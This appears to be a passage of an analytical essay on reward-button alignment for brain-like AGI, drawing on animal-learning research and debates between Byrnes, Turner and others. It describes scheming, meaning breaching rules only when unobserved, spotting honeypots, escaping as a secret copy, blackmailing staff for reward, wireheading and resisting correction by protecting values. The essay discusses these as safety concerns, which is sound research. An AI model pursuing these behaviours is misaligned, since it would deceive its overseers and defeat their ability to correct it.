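To find out whether the AGI values the press itself, the overseer has to separate the task from the press. In the next table, the AGI initially values both at 1, and each row shows its values after three trials of one kind.

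| What happens on each trial | Value of the task | Value of the press |
|---|---|---|
| The AGI finishes the task, but no press or reward follows | 0.125 | 1 |
| The overseer presses although there was no task, and reward follows | 1 | 1 |
| The AGI finishes the task and sees the press, but no reward arrives | 0.5 | 0.125 |

When the press stops coming, the task's value falls from 1 to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. The press keeps its full value because the AGI has never seen a press without a reward. This AGI would ignore the task but still take a press if someone offered one.

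When the overseer presses the button though the AGI has done no work, the AGI's value estimates for the press and the task don't change, because the press brings exactly the reward it expected and the task isn't involved. But the AGI now knows a way to get presses without doing the work. With a discount factor of 0.9, the task is worth 0.9 and an immediate press is worth 1, so the AGI prefers the press that requires no work. Any negative reward from doing the work has the same effect.

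The last row shows what happens if someone disconnects the button. The press loses its value first, and the task loses its value one step later. Under this rule, the value of a press is the reward the AGI has learned to expect after it, so the press would not keep its value for long without the reward.

If the overseer presses after every finished task, as Byrnes recommends, the AGI never has the experience in the first row, so the task keeps a value of its own. She can avoid this problem by rewarding many different tasks. If she rewards ten tasks once each, the value of the press rises to 0.999, while no task's value rises above 0.5, because each has had only one update.

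### Why a few presses might be enough

Byrnes doesn't expect to need many repetitions, because a planner can build on one good experience, as the diner does after one good meal. In the first table, the task still has a value of 0 after one trial, but the press already has a value of 0.5. Since the overseer has promised a press for finishing the task, the AGI can immediately score the plan of finishing it at 0.5. That is only half of the true value, but it is still the highest score if every other plan scores 0.

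Byrnes uses a trip to a candy store to explain how a plan gets its score. Thinking of going to the store brings to mind eating candy. Eating candy has come just before reward many times, so the thought of it feels good now and makes the whole plan seem good. Byrnes doesn't think the brain adds up discounted future rewards or has to predict its own future feelings. Just as thinking of the store brings candy to mind, the thought of finishing the solar cell would bring to mind the overseer's hand on the button.

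A reader asked Byrnes how this fits with animal training, which usually takes many small steps. A trainer who wants a dog to walk on its hind legs has to reward it for rough approximations, a method called *shaping*. Byrnes replied that dogs need shaping because they don't understand English, and that if they did, the trainer could promise a treat and the dog would try.

Rats can link an event to a reward that has never directly followed it. *Prediction Error*, a commentary in the journal eLife, discusses an experiment in which rats first heard a clicker followed by a tone, with no reward. They later learned that the tone came before a reward, and they connected the clicker with the reward too. The commentary gives two possible explanations. The tone might remind the rats of the clicker, so that both become associated with the reward, or the rats might mentally replay the two sequences afterwards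 and learn from the replay as if it were real. Either process would help a learner learn more from each press. However, the chain from clicker to reward has only two links, far fewer than the thousands in a year-long engineering project.

### What animals do with signals of reward

Byrnes's argument requires that a learner will come to work for a signal that precedes reward. Psychologists have tested this in animals since the 1930s.

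In 1936 John Wolfe taught chimpanzees to put poker chips into a vending machine that gave a grape for each chip. The chimpanzees worked for chips about as readily as for food. They preferred white chips, worth one grape, to brass chips, which were worth nothing, and they liked blue chips, worth two grapes, best. A year later John Cowles showed that chimpanzees could learn new tasks when the only immediate reward was a chip to exchange later. A chip resembles a button press because it has no natural appeal and comes between the work and the reward. The chimpanzees may have wanted chips only for the grapes, as people mostly want money for what it buys. A builder worried about wireheading needs to know whether a learner values the press itself, because a learner that cares only about the reward that follows has good reason to bypass the press.

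Experiments on rats come closer to separating these motives. In a common procedure, a lever slides into the cage for eight seconds and withdraws, and then a food pellet drops into a cup some distance away. The rat doesn't need to do anything to get the food. Some rats, called *sign-trackers*, come to approach, grasp and bite the lever. Others, called *goal-trackers*, go to the food cup as soon as the lever appears. In 2009 Terry Robinson and Shelly Flagel let both kinds of rat poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear briefly, without any food. The sign-trackers poked more than the goal-trackers did. They had come to want the lever itself, whereas the goal-trackers mainly used it to predict food.

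Flagel and colleagues reported in 2011 that the two kinds of rat also differ in how the brain chemical dopamine responds. Since the 1990s many neuroscientists have thought that bursts of dopamine carry something like the prediction error in the temporal-difference rule. If so, the burst should move from the food to the lever as the rat learns that the lever comes first. It did so in a selectively bred line of rats that mostly sign-tracked, but not in one that mostly goal-tracked. A drug that blocks dopamine's effects prevented rats from learning to sign-track, but goal-trackers given the drug still learned that the lever predicted food.

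These rats all had the same lever, pellets and timing, but they came to want different things. No one could have told from the log of rewards alone which rats would bite the lever. Similarly, a builder can't tell what an AGI wants from the record of presses alone, because its wants also depend on how it learns. Copies of one AGI would start out more alike than two rats do, but a new version with a different learning algorithm might respond to the same presses like the other kind of rat. The comparison with the button is inexact because a goal-tracking rat can walk to a food cup, while the AGI's reward arrives inside its own program, and the press may be the last thing it can see before the reward.

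Timing and earlier experience also affect which signal an animal learns to respond to. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin trained rats to expect an electric shock after a noise, then presented the noise and a light together before the shock. The light alone later barely frightened these rats, but rats that had only been trained with the noise and light together were very frightened of it. The first group could already predict the shock from the noise, so they had nothing new to learn from the light. Kamin called this effect *blocking*.

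The prediction error explains blocking if the value of a moment is the sum of the values of everything the learner notices in it. Suppose a lamp on the AGI's server has lit up just before every reward for weeks, so its value is now 1. The builder then installs a camera that lets the AGI see the lamp and the press together. The AGI expects a reward of 1 and gets 1, so the error is zero and the press gains no value. An AGI that understood the connection might still seek presses, but only to light the lamp. If it had seen the lamp and the press together from the start, with a learning rate of 0.5, a single reward would have raised the value of each to 0.5, and learning would have stopped because their sum was 1. So the builder should show the press from the first reward and remove other signals that come with it.

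Wanting can also change without any new reward, which complicates the comparison with drugs. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that one lever preceded a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats hated the water and learned to turn away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made them crave salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it at once, although they had never tasted the salt while it was pleasant. A single stored value for the lever can't explain this, since that value would still have been negative. The rats must have learned that the lever predicted salt, which another part of the brain could re-evaluate. If a reward button delivers only a number, an AGI has nothing comparable to learn about the reward.

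Byrnes himself warns against reading too much into such experiments, writing in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* that it is hard to infer the algorithm in an animal's brain from its behaviour without already having a good theory. Neuroscientists also disagree about how far the temporal-difference rule explains dopamine. Guests on a podcast hosted by Middlebrooks (2024), for example, discuss results that temporal-difference theories fail to predict. These studies are good evidence that animals can come to desire signals of reward, but much weaker evidence that an AGI would come to desire the press.

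### Turner's trash collector

The best-known argument that a learner might not care about the button is in AI safety researcher Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner disputes the common assumption that a system trained by reward must end up pursuing reward. He argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and decisions led up to it, and he renames it the "cognition-updater" to avoid suggesting that it must be pleasant or desirable.

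In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a trash can. The AI is probably thinking about the trash and the can while it does this, so the reward strengthens habits such as grabbing trash when it comes into view. Later the AI learns that the button causes these updates to its habits and that it could press the button itself. Turner doubts that it would, because none of its past rewards strengthened thoughts about getting updates. The AI can also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press again and to care less about trash, which is a bad outcome by its current values, so it leaves the button alone. Turner compares it to a person who avoids cocaine because she knows what it would do to her. He advises keeping the button away from an AI that is still too naive to foresee these effects.

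Byrnes thinks that he and Turner are both right, though their claims seem to conflict. In *Reward button alignment*, he takes Turner to be denying that every AGI will inevitably want the button pressed. He himself claims that a builder who wants an AGI to have this desire can produce it by following the instructions. He also points out that they have different algorithms in mind. Turner was writing mainly about *policy-gradient* methods, in which reward directly makes recent actions more likely, as it does in COACH. Some of these methods also train a value function, but they use it only to calculate updates, not to choose actions. The AI observes a press rather than performing it, so seeing one need not make the prospect of another affect its later choices. Byrnes's planner, by contrast, gives the press a value and then looks for plans that lead to it.

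Turner and Byrnes also set up the training differently. Turner's trainer rewards trash collection directly, while the AI's attention is on the trash. Byrnes's overseer first makes the press itself attractive, then uses it to reward work, so the AI does the work purely as a means to a press. One reader of Byrnes's post compared this to the difference between someone who writes books because she enjoys writing and someone who writes them for money. The reader thought it safer to reward tasks directly, since a person who works for money has a motive to steal it. Byrnes agrees that an AGI that wanted to do the task for its own sake would be much better, but he thinks it is harder to produce than Turner or the reader supposes.

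Other people think Turner underestimates how often reward is the target. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports that gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, considers it the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is most plausible for algorithms that plan. A program that only searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward can fairly be said to aim at reward. Byrnes's AGI also plans, but it scores plans with a learned value function, which may have learned to assign value to the press itself. If a builder replaced that function with a direct prediction of the reward signal, a plan to join the wires would score as well as a plan to earn a press. Byrnes's distinction between wanting the press and wanting the signal therefore depends on a design choice.

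Turner now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously. He had expected a system to learn about reward only after it had acquired other values, as children come to love their friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system. But language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that this later training could strengthen. The same concern applies to Byrnes's AGI, which is supposed to understand the world before anyone presses the button. By then it might know that its own program contains a reward function. When the reward comes, "she pressed the button" and "my reward went up" could both be active thoughts, and both could get some of the credit.

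### A cleverer learner with odder desires

Even if the first presses work as Byrnes expects, the AGI's desire for presses might change as it becomes more capable. One reader of *Reward button alignment* pointed out that addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, or to find a better one. An AGI might likewise come to pursue the internal state that a press produces, or a more extreme state that no press could produce. It might pursue some abstract pattern that it happened to be thinking about whenever the button was pressed. It might also see the desire for presses as foreign to its other goals and try to remove it.

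Byrnes answers the worry about odd desires by pointing to continual learning. Many of today's systems stop learning once they are released, so a mistaken goal can persist. A brain-like AGI would keep learning. Suppose it decides that it likes red buttons in general and arranges for someone to press a different one. No reward comes, and it is disappointed. If it had valued the other button at 0.8, three such disappointments at a learning rate of 0.5 would lower that value to 0.1. Byrnes thinks the AGI would soon learn that only the real button satisfies it. He says the same about videos of the button, and compares the AGI to a depressed woman who puts on the jazz she used to love, finds that she no longer enjoys it, and turns it off.

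Continual learning corrects only mistakes that leave the AGI with less reward. If the AGI builds a second button and wires it to its own reward input, or joins the wires behind the wall, it gets the reward, and continual learning strengthens the desire that led it to do so. Byrnes relies on physical security and cybersecurity to prevent this, and accepts that they will not stop a superintelligence. Continual learning also can't correct an action that the AGI can't undo, or a belief about something that it deliberately never tries.

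The participant who had asked about the mathematician also argued that an AGI's desires might shift as it understood more. A very simple AGI would be happy with a video of the button, and a somewhat smarter one would care about the actual button. A slightly smarter one still would notice the wire, then the reward input at the other end, and might come to want those instead. The participant doubted that a builder could stop this shift at the right point. Byrnes replied that he likes to think he is pretty smart, and he still doesn't want to take highly addictive drugs. He argued that the AGI would use its current values to judge a plan to join the wires, and that knowing more about wires wouldn't change those values. The same participant found the drug example unconvincing, because people care about the real world as a result of evolution, and an AGI that learned only from its own rewards would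 lack that concern.

Byrnes says that addicts want to quit because the drug interferes with their many other innate drives. An AGI with no other drives would have no such reason to disown its desire for presses. He also expects a brain-like AGI to know something about its own values and to want to keep them. If presses are all it values, it would protect that desire. But if it already values something else when button training starts, it would resist the training, as Turner's trash collector does. The reset before the first press therefore matters even more than the comparison with depression suggests. Byrnes believes that the reset need not ruin the AGI's abilities, but he offers no experiment in which someone erased everything a capable planner valued and left its knowledge intact.

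The reset also cannot stop other things from soon gaining value. Another reader asked whether a reflective AGI would endorse only the desire for presses, or also the other values it picked up while working for them. In the worked example, the task ends up worth almost as much as the press. In a real project, value would also spread to the sight of the overseer walking towards the button, and to useful knowledge, money and influence. These need not compete with the press while the AGI treats them as means to it, but the AGI might come to want some of them for their own sake. In *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of his series on brain-like AGI, Byrnes lists ambiguous rewards and misplaced credit among the obstacles to giving an AGI the desires its builders intend. A conspicuous button makes both less likely at the start of training, when the AGI has had only a few presses and little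 else to value.

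## A hidden button: what the learner comes to value instead

If an AGI would come to want button presses because it can see them, a builder can try hiding them. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes describes this as a modest change to his plan, with an AGI that writes emails as the example. When the AGI clicks "send", the builder sometimes pauses the program. A person then reads and scores the email, and the score goes straight to the AGI's reward input when the program restarts. The AGI notices no gap, so the reward seems to come from sending the email. Byrnes compares this to the satisfaction a hungry person gets from swallowing food.

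The AGI never sees a hand move towards the button or a frown before a punishment. The last thing it observes before the reward is its own action, so most of the credit goes to that action instead of the button press. The builder hopes that the AGI will come to like writing good emails for their own sake and won't care about a button it has never seen.

### Cookies and clouds

Two of Byrnes's thought experiments show why hiding the reward might matter. In the first, a machine gives someone a cookie whenever something arbitrary happens, such as a wispy cloud passing overhead. She comes to want the cookies but remains indifferent to the clouds. If she found a way to open the machine and take the cookies, she would do it and never think about clouds again. Like the press of a visible button, the cookie is conspicuous and comes just before the reward.

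In the second case, someone has secretly put a radio-controlled device in her brain's reward system. He watches her through a one-way mirror and triggers the device whenever she looks at a wispy cloud. This time there is no cookie, so she comes to like looking at wispy clouds. If he later explains what he has been doing, she won't immediately stop wanting to look at them. Byrnes isn't sure whether she would keep liking it. If she did, an AGI that found out about its hidden button might also keep preferring its work.

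But she likes *looking* at clouds, and she needn't care whether there are clouds where she can't see them. Byrnes makes the same point about soft pillows, which he likes to put his head on but otherwise doesn't care about. An AGI rewarded for sending helpful emails could come to like sending them without caring what happens to the people who receive them.

The reward also does little to determine the AGI's motives. Suppose the AGI gets a good score for telling the overseer something because it believes it's true. Sooner or later it will say something it only 95% believes, and if the overseer can't tell the difference, the score will be the same. Then it will say something it only 90% believes. Over time, its value function comes to depend on what it says and does rather than why. Byrnes thinks of "trying to be helpful" as partly a state of mind, which a score for outward behaviour can't single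 out.

### Why missed misconduct matters

Byrnes's main argument against the hidden button is that overseers miss things. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he writes that punishing an AGI for lying and stealing looks the same as punishing it for getting caught. He thinks an AGI can't learn to want to follow rules without sometimes breaking them, because it learns from the difference in reward. The overseer will catch many of these breaches but miss some, especially the subtle ones. A breach she misses earns the same reward as good work, or more if it made the work look better. Following the rules therefore earns reward fairly reliably, but following them except when nobody will notice always earns at least as much. Since learning moves the value function towards whatever predicts reward best, the AGI ends up with the second policy.

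Suppose the AGI earns 1 each time it obeys a rule. A breach that nobody sees earns 1.5, because the shortcut makes the work look better, and a breach that the overseer catches earns −5. She misses what happens on 10% of occasions. The average reward per occasion for each policy is then:

- always obeying: 1
- always breaching: 0.1 · 1.5 + 0.9 · (−5) = −4.35
- breaching only when unseen: 0.1 · 1.5 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.05

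| Share of occasions unseen | Always obeying | Always breaching | Breaching only when unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | −4.35 | 1.05 |
| 1% | 1 | −4.935 | 1.005 |
| 0.1% | 1 | −4.9935 | 1.0005 |

Better detection narrows the gap between the honest policy and the sneaky one, but closes it only if the overseer misses nothing. Harsher punishment doesn't help here, because this AGI never gets caught. Raising the penalty for a caught breach from 5 to 50 would leave the last column unchanged.

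That column assumes that the AGI can always tell when nobody is looking. If it has to guess, and thinks the probability of going unseen is p, a breach pays only if

1.5p − 5(1 − p) > 1

which means that p has to be above 12/13, or about 92%. Suppose its guesses are right 95% of the time, on seen and unseen occasions alike. With 10% of occasions unseen, it would earn only about 0.78 on average by acting on them, which is less than it would get by always obeying. To gain anything, it would have to guess right about 99.1% of the time, or about 99.9% if the overseer missed only 1% of occasions. Better detection therefore also makes the remaining gain much harder to get. Harsher punishment, too, makes breaches riskier for an AGI that has to guess. These effects are weaker for misconduct that the AGI knows she can't check, such as claiming to have considered an alternative that it never thought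 about.

The example also depends on unseen breaches earning more reward than obedience. If both earned 1, the reward would give the AGI no reason to prefer either.

Even with these rewards, the AGI might never discover the sneaky policy. If it treats all breaches as one kind of act, its first will probably be caught, and with a learning rate of 0.5 this lowers the value it assigns to breaching from 0 to −2.5. It may then stop before it learns that some breaches increase its reward. Byrnes expects the AGI to learn the difference anyway, because many breaches are too small or ambiguous to look like breaches. For example, it might leave out something barely worth mentioning and get a slightly better score. Since its reward depends heavily on what the overseer notices, its world model should also become detailed about what she notices. It would then have separate concepts for misconduct she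 would notice and misconduct she wouldn't, and could like the second while disliking the first.

### Setting traps

An overseer could respond by setting *honeypots*, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, such as an internet connection that only seems unguarded. Suppose one apparent opportunity in ten is a honeypot that the AGI can't recognise. With the payoffs above, taking every opportunity would earn 0.9 · 1.5 − 0.1 · 5 = 0.85 on average, compared with 1 for obeying, so an AGI that knew this would obey. Byrnes accepts that honeypots might restrain an AGI, though he expects a very powerful AGI to recognise them.

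Byrnes doesn't think punishing an AGI for falling into traps would stop it from wanting to misbehave. He compares the AGI to a prisoner whom the guards have caught and harshly punished several times for trying to escape. One day a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus is waiting to take everyone to a country that won't send them back. If punishment had removed the man's wish to escape, he would stay in the empty prison until the police arrived. Byrnes finds that absurd, because the man has only learned that attempts like his earlier ones fail.

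The comparison has a weakness, since the prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him. An AGI that gets its desires from reward would first have to learn to want what the trap offers. Byrnes's other example fits better. Someone who likes good scones because she has eaten some, and then buys a lousy one, concludes that this scone was lousy and still wants good ones. For an AGI, the good scones would be the breaches that earned reward because nobody noticed, so the argument depends on the AGI having committed enough of them. Byrnes recommends traps as a check on whether training has worked, but not as the main way of giving an AGI good motives.

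### From small breaches to an escaped copy

Byrnes worries about much greater harm than a misleading email. He expects the AGI to want to send a secret copy of itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and power by any means available. Such a copy would help with almost any goal the AGI might have. If the AGI wants to write an excellent scientific paper, the copy could run extra experiments or hire ghostwriters. If it wants the reward signal, the copy could blackmail the laboratory's staff into setting the reward to its maximum. By Byrnes's argument, the hidden-button AGI could therefore want the copy even if it sincerely wanted to write good papers and didn't care about reward itself.

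Byrnes admits that this isn't a proof, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the best strategy. His original post put more weight on a gradual progression from flattery to manipulation, and from not mentioning borderline matters to hiding evidence. After criticism from a reader he thanks as Rohin, he gave this point less prominence and noted that it wasn't decisive. He now relies more on the argument that an AGI that has learned to like small unnoticed breaches would generalise and also like the idea of a large one.

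He explains this with a child who gets a thrill from climbing a hill or a play structure and then says he would like to go to outer space. The child means it, though he can't get there and his parents could easily stop him. To prevent the wish itself, they would have to follow him around and keep him from getting a thrill from any high place. The example shows that a desire can extend far beyond the experiences that produced it. It doesn't show that this particular desire would, since a child who loves climbing frames may still dislike aeroplanes, and the child has innate drives that an AGI might lack.

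One reader argued that training rewards an AI for what it does over a limited period, so secret power-seeking should become attractive only if it pays off within that period. If that period is short, the reader thought, Byrnes should conclude that scheming might happen, not that the method is doomed. Byrnes replied that this doesn't hold for learners that plan as people do. His ten-year-old son, for example, has a 30-year career plan. A planner can judge a distant outcome by whether the idea of it seems good, even if it has never been rewarded for anything so far off. Another reader expected training periods to grow anyway, possibly to a year or even ten, because many valuable tasks take that long.

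The AGI could care about the overseer's verdict without thinking about getting caught. In Byrnes's analysis, it could care explicitly or implicitly, for example by disliking only the kinds of cheating that an outsider could recognise. He considers the implicit version the best that a hidden button can realistically achieve. Such an AGI might not want to force the overseer to approve of its work, because it values the verdict she would give under the present procedure. But it would still see nothing wrong with cheating that she couldn't detect.

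### Whether the honest rule is simpler

Byrnes argues that an AGI could learn "follow the rules unless nobody will notice" even though "follow the rules" seems simpler. Learning algorithms often favour simple patterns, but in his view this preference decides between two rules only if experience doesn't, and here the AGI has been rewarded for breaches that nobody noticed. He says that reinforcement learners already handle exceptions well when these help to predict reward. A program like MuZero, for example, can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue.

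In this exchange, too, he corrected himself, changing a sentence that implied an AI couldn't be dangerous if it was unable to develop complicated preferences. Jeremy Gillen had pointed out the mistake.

The Pac-Man example supports Byrnes less well when detection is good. Blue ghosts appear often and are worth many points, so a player that ignored them would lose a lot. In the worked example with 1% of occasions unseen, ignoring the exception loses only 0.005 reward per occasion on average, so an algorithm with a moderate preference for simple rules might never learn it. But on the rare unseen occasions, a breach still earns 50% more reward than obedience, so a learner that picks up patterns from only a few examples could learn the exception.

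In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes also questions whether the honest rule is simpler. To follow either "don't be misleading" or "don't get caught being misleading", the AGI has to model what the other person believes. He is fairly sure that it would learn the second rule first, because people get visibly annoyed when they notice that someone has misled them. If so, the builder couldn't solve the problem by stopping training before the AGI learned the exceptions, since its motives would be wrong from the first update.

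This last point applies better to an AGI that can see its overseer's face. The hidden-button design deliberately removes the annoyed expression, so the AGI can't start by learning to avoid "she will look annoyed". It would have to work out from its scores what she notices, which may take longer. Byrnes doesn't expect this to save the design, because a capable AGI would eventually form a concept of how people judge its work. Wherever that concept predicted the score better than a concept like honesty, it would get the credit for the score instead.

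### Overseers who improve with the learner

The overseer could improve as the AGI becomes cleverer. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about approaches that use reinforcement learning only with a reward function that gets smarter in parallel with the learner. Byrnes isn't sure what Christiano had in mind, but supposes AI assistants might help the overseer catch misconduct. He first objected that the assistants wouldn't be perfect, so the AGI would still learn to avoid getting caught.

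A critic in the comments thought this was the wrong standard, arguing that the assistants need only be good enough that the AGI can't systematically exploit them, which is demanding but much easier than perfection. The critic also accused Byrnes of assuming that the adversary's abilities are perfect but that every helpful AI has weaknesses. The critic responded to the worry that the assistants might be scheming too by saying that one can start with a human who isn't scheming and use each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next AI.

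Byrnes accepted part of this and rewrote the passage more than once. He now agrees that assistants might keep an AGI of similar ability from getting far in a gradual progression from flattery to manipulation. He still thinks the AGI would want to escape if it were certain of getting away with it, because the assistants would miss at least some small breaches.

Expected reward supports the critic's view of behaviour, because an AGI that can't reliably tell when it is unobserved loses reward by gambling that it is. Whether the critic is also right about desires depends on how much the AGI learns from a few lucky breaches. If it gets away with one in a thousand tasks and can't tell afterwards why that one succeeded, it has little evidence from which to learn a desire to sneak. If it understands exactly why the overseer missed the breach, one example could be enough to teach it that desire.

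A builder could instead train a program on examples that people have labelled as good or bad, and let it score the AGI in secret. Byrnes thinks this would probably be worse than a human overseer. Such programs tend to give strange scores to inputs unlike their training examples, and reinforcement learning is good at finding them. The builder could penalise anything unfamiliar, but this would also discourage the AGI from having the new ideas it is meant to produce.

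### A learner that protects its values

So far, rewards have changed the AGI's values without the AGI trying to influence the process, but a capable AGI might try. A learner that understands itself can deliberately avoid situations where the reward would change what it wants. Byrnes calls this *deliberate incomplete exploration*, where exploration is the reinforcement learning term for trying new actions and getting into new situations. For example, he has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted.

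Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* relies on the same idea. Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning algorithms eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. One of these algorithms, value iteration, keeps a table of the value of every situation and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to those that lead to it. If a very rewarding drug were available on the other side of the world, value would spread back until the learner set off to get the drug. But the proofs assume that the learner takes every possibility into account, including those it has never tried. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself. Turner concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the proofs about an intelligent agent in the real world, which may never try the drug.

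A reader applied Turner's trash collector example to the hidden button. The reader argued that if the AGI developed stable values centred on its work before it discovered the button, it would leave the button alone, as the trash collector does. It might also refuse to watch any signal that came half a second before each reward, to avoid becoming addicted to the signal.

Byrnes agrees that a capable AGI would usually try to preserve its values. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he imagines a man campaigning for nuclear disarmament who is offered a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. The man refuses because he wants the campaign to succeed, and the drug would make him stop working on it. Byrnes calls preserving one's values a very strong default but not a certainty, since people often welcome how their values change with age. An AGI could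 also protect its values by means that people lack, such as lowering its learning rate or building a way to inspect and undo changes to them.

He objects that this protects bad values as well as good ones. The AGI can only start protecting its values once it understands itself and can foresee how experience would change them. By then, many of its small breaches will have gone unnoticed, so it may be protecting "seem to complete the task" instead of "complete the task". It would then also resist the overseer's attempts to correct it. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls a similar behaviour *exploration hacking*, a name that reflects this drawback.

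An AGI with good values, such as a love of its work, might still take the button away from the overseer, even if it never wanted the button pressed. Turner quotes a remark by Quintin Pope, who discussed these ideas with him, that an AI would probably want control over the button to prevent updates it didn't endorse.

The builder could also protect good motives by switching off updates to the value function once the AGI seemed to have them, while letting its world model keep learning. Byrnes considers this less crazy than it sounds, but thinks that a single cut-off point is too crude and would create problems of its own. The result would depend on which desires the AGI happened to acquire first. A more serious problem is that concepts such as "helpful" are loose bundles of associations that can conflict in new situations. Byrnes's example is talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out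 of his faith, which some people would consider helpful and others wouldn't. A person who isn't sure can think about it and see how she feels, but an AGI without human-like social drives has no such feelings to consult. Once its value function stops updating, new rewards can't settle the question either.

### Why present models are weak evidence

When Byrnes published his argument in July 2025, an obvious objection was that developers already trained chatbots on human ratings, and these chatbots showed no sign of wanting to launch coups in foreign countries. Byrnes points out that reinforcement plays a small part in a chatbot's abilities and mostly rewards the model for a single reply or a short task, which limits what it could gain from a long-term scheme.

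He is less confident about models trained by reinforcement on tasks with checkable answers, such as passing software tests, because he thinks this training gradually dilutes the good behaviour a model picked up from human text. He said such training might eventually produce the kind of scheming he describes if developers took it very far and also began to reward results over longer periods.

Developers have good commercial reasons to fix lying, and Byrnes expects them to succeed when they can detect it. He says OpenAI's model o3 lied a lot, but its lies were obvious, and developers know how to train away obvious misbehaviour. An AGI that behaved well whenever anyone could check would show them no misbehaviour to correct, and it could earn them a great deal of money in the meantime.

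## Testing what a reward-trained system is after

An AGI that wants its work done and one that wants its overseer's approval behave alike as long as the overseer rewards only good work. To tell them apart, the overseer has to create a situation in which the two motives lead to different actions. Psychologists faced the same problem with rats that press levers for food, and around 1980 they developed two ways to create such a situation.

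### Two tests from animal learning

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them a second kind for free. They then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds, so that it came to dislike that kind. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but without delivering any food. Rats that disliked the pellets they had worked for pressed less than rats that disliked the free ones. No rat had ever pressed the lever and got a pellet it disliked, so the rats must have combined their knowledge of what the lever produced with their new dislike of it. This test is called *outcome devaluation*.

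Adams reported in 1982 that devaluing the reward reduced rats' pressing after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500. Psychologists call pressing that persists after devaluation a habit, because it no longer depends on how much the animal values the result.

To try this on a button-trained AGI, the builder could disconnect the button and press it a few times while the AGI has no work to do. As in the earlier worked example, this removes most of a press's value to the AGI. She then offers the AGI its old task, improving a solar cell. If it refuses, it had been working for presses. If it carries on, it may want the cell, or it may be relying on an old estimate of the task's value, which these presses didn't change. So she also needs the opposite test, in which she makes the cell useless, for example by closing the only factory that could build it, but still promises a press for the design.

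The second method, *contingency degradation*, leaves the reward as attractive as before but makes the work unnecessary. In 1980 Lynn Hammond trained thirsty rats to press a lever for water, then made water just as likely when they didn't press. Pressing still brought water as often as before, yet the rats pressed less. What had changed was this difference:

ΔP = P(reward | work) − P(reward | no work)

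If an AGI gets a button press in 80% of the hours it works and in none of the hours it is idle, ΔP is 0.8. If the overseer also presses in 80% of its idle hours, ΔP is 0, and an AGI that wants only presses has no reason to work. Free rewards might also make a learner want reward less in general. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson controlled for this in 1998 by training rats to earn two foods with two different actions, then giving them one of the foods for free. The rats mainly reduced the action that earned that food.

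The table shows what each test should reveal about an AGI with a single, simple motive.

| Test | Wants the cell | Wants the press | Wants the reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AGI sees presses without reward until it stops valuing them, then gets the task | Works | Stops | Stops |
| The AGI only learns that someone has cut the wire, then gets the task and the promise of a press | Works | Works at first | Stops |
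| The overseer presses as often for idleness as for work | Works | Stops | Stops |
| The cell becomes useless, but the overseer promises a press | Stops | Works | Works |

Cutting the wire is the only one of these tests that distinguishes an AGI that wants the button pressed from one that wants the reward signal. An AGI that values the press itself would keep working for presses until a few of them had produced no signal.

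These predictions can fail if the AGI plans ahead. An AGI that wants button presses might keep working through a month in which it gets them whether or not it works, because it expects the overseer to bring back the old rule and remember whether it was idle. Continued work is therefore weaker evidence about what the AGI wants than stopping is.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, created a similar conflict in language models by changing what a model believed about its *grader*, the process that scores its work. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition covers both a model that seeks approval for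 its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid being modified.

The researchers tried the easiest method, stating the grader's preference in the prompt, but models sometimes recognised the stated conflict as a test and answered as they thought the evaluator wanted. They therefore taught models what the grader prefers through *synthetic document finetuning*, which is further training on invented memos, news articles and textbooks written as if some claim were true. Each set of beliefs took about 4,600 documents. These described what a grader rewards but never how AI models respond to it, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

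Planting one belief in a model wasn't enough to show what it was after. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may assume that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of a fictional European law on coding style, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and followed the law.

The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite pairs of beliefs. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use comprehensions:

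gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, users prefer f)

Here f is the coding style and R is the share of answers that use it. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The researchers repeated the test with either OpenAI's leadership or the fictional law in place of users. They also repeated it for two other matters of taste, quotation marks and error handling.

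To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party each time. When the style was comprehensions, the grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and the original model's existing lean towards the grader. Because a single reading can be wrong about whom a model serves, comparing a model before and after training is more reliable.

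### What changed during o3's training

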